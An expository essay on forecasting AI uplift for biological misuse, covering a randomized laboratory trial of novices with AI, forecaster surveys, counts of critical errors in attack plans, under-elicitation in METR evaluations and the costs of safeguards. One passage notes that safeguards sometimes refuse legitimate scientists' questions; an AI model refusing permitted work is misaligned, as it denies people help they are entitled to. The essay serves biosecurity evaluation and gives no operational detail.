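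In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

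AI did seem to help people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. They estimated from pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But unsound advice can cancel the benefit of speed. On one task, participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but they asked for the right materials no more often than the others did because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

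So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models.

The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), and reported their predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows their median predictions alongside the earlier forecast about the virology test.

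| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match a top team on the virology test? | after 2030 | by April 2025 |
| How many novices with AI will complete the core tasks? | 27% | 5.2% |
| How many novices without AI will? | 12% | 6.6% |

The two panels differed, but their forecasts together suggest that forecasters expected AI to give expert answers later than it did and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner. Correcting for unsound reasoning would have improved the laboratory forecast but made the test forecast less accurate by moving its predicted date even later.

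After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what their estimate would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%. That is a smaller increase than the 2025 panel gave for a test score, although success in a laboratory would be more direct evidence of danger. The two panels had different members and defined an outbreak differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the earlier panel may have given the test score too much weight.

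The trial's findings apply only to the models of its time. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in October 2026 that concerning results in biology trials were one reason for the company's strong safeguards.

### Counting critical errors

One mistake can make a mostly correct plan fail, so some developers ask experts whether a plan contains errors that would stop it from working. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI had improved novices' attack plans somewhat, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes. In a 2026 evaluation, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on a partial-credit scale with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, yet the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. A forecast that tracked only the average score would show large gains even though the number of fully viable plans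 stayed at zero.

Counting the errors gives a forecaster more information. If critical errors occur independently, with an average of λ per plan, the share of plans with none is about e<sup>−λ</sup>.

| Average critical errors per plan | Plans with none |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

If the average number of errors per plan falls from four to two, few plans are usable even then, and an evaluator who looks at a dozen may well find only one or two. But halving the average twice more would make most plans usable. Evaluators can therefore use the average error count as a warning while the share of flawless plans is still close to zero.

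The number of critical errors in a plan depends on who will use it. An expert may fix in minutes an error that would stop a novice, so graders need to specify the user before they call an error critical. Graders can also miss mistakes that would show up only in the laboratory, which would make a plan look more dangerous than it is.

### Tests that draw out too little

Audits of reasoning are meant to find undeserved credit. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also worry about the opposite error, in which a test fails to show what a model can do. METR checked for this in several ways with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Running the model with other software seemed to make it perform worse, and raising the token budget above five million per attempt helped little.

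Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this correction is biased upwards because its staff had looked for faults only in failed runs. The same correction raised GPT-5's horizon by a similar amount, 28%, so it raised the estimates but hardly affected the trend.

The laboratory trial may also have underestimated AI. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, participants who used AI more were no more successful at the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this, so heavier use alone might not have helped. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

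In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the trial adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The researcher also notes that the trial covered only novices, and calls for trials with teams of experts. OpenAI has described a more favourable arrangement, in which GPT-5 worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. Each round produced real results that could reveal mistakes.

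The user's skill also matters, because an expert is more likely than a novice to catch errors. In the 20-step example, catching nine errors in ten raised the success rate from 36% to 90%. Unsound reasoning therefore protects better against novices than against experts. A forecaster who deducts unsound successes but makes no allowance for better tools or more skilled users will tend to warn too late.

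### False alarms and late warnings

A false alarm has real costs. Safeguards take engineers months to build, may delay a release, and sometimes refuse legitimate questions from scientists. A late warning leaves people exposed to a danger that the safeguards could have reduced. If a false alarm costs C and a late warning costs L, and the safeguards would prevent the loss entirely, a developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds

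C / L

If a late warning is 50 times as harmful as an early one, the developer should add safeguards at any probability above 2%. Suppose the accuracy trend implies a 30% chance that a model will become dangerous within six months, and a correction for unsound reasoning lowers that to 10%. Both probabilities are above 2%, so the developer should add safeguards either way. If safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the cut-off rises to 4% and the decision stays the same.

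Experts think safeguards could prevent much of the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the baseline, when the panel also assumed that AI companies had measures against misuse of their models and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

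People who would discount accuracy trends point out that tests differ from messy practical work. In a 2025 report, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on practical ability, because agents that solved hour-long coding problems also made disastrous errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

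People who oppose the discount worry that better evidence will come too late. AI Frontiers presents the virology scores as a sign that public AI systems could soon turn amateurs into capable threats. The METR post notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and it proposes running such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some major biology benchmarks, and the post describes a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost.

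The disagreement is partly about what a test score can show. A model is unlikely to give expert help if it scores below experts even when lucky answers and shortcuts count, and evaluators have made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. Low accuracy can therefore help rule out a danger, and companies used biology benchmarks this way until models overtook the experts, but high accuracy doesn't establish that the danger is real. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

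Accuracy trends and audited results can also inform different decisions. The METR post distinguishes between when to start building safeguards and when they must work reliably. The accuracy trend usually gives the earlier date, which suits deciding when to start because safeguards take months to build and test. Laboratory trials and counts of critical errors are better evidence for when safeguards must work reliably.

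That division works only if the developer can still change its mind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a trial gives a worrying result. But it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so if it is considering publication, it needs working safeguards, or a decision not to publish, by the earlier date.
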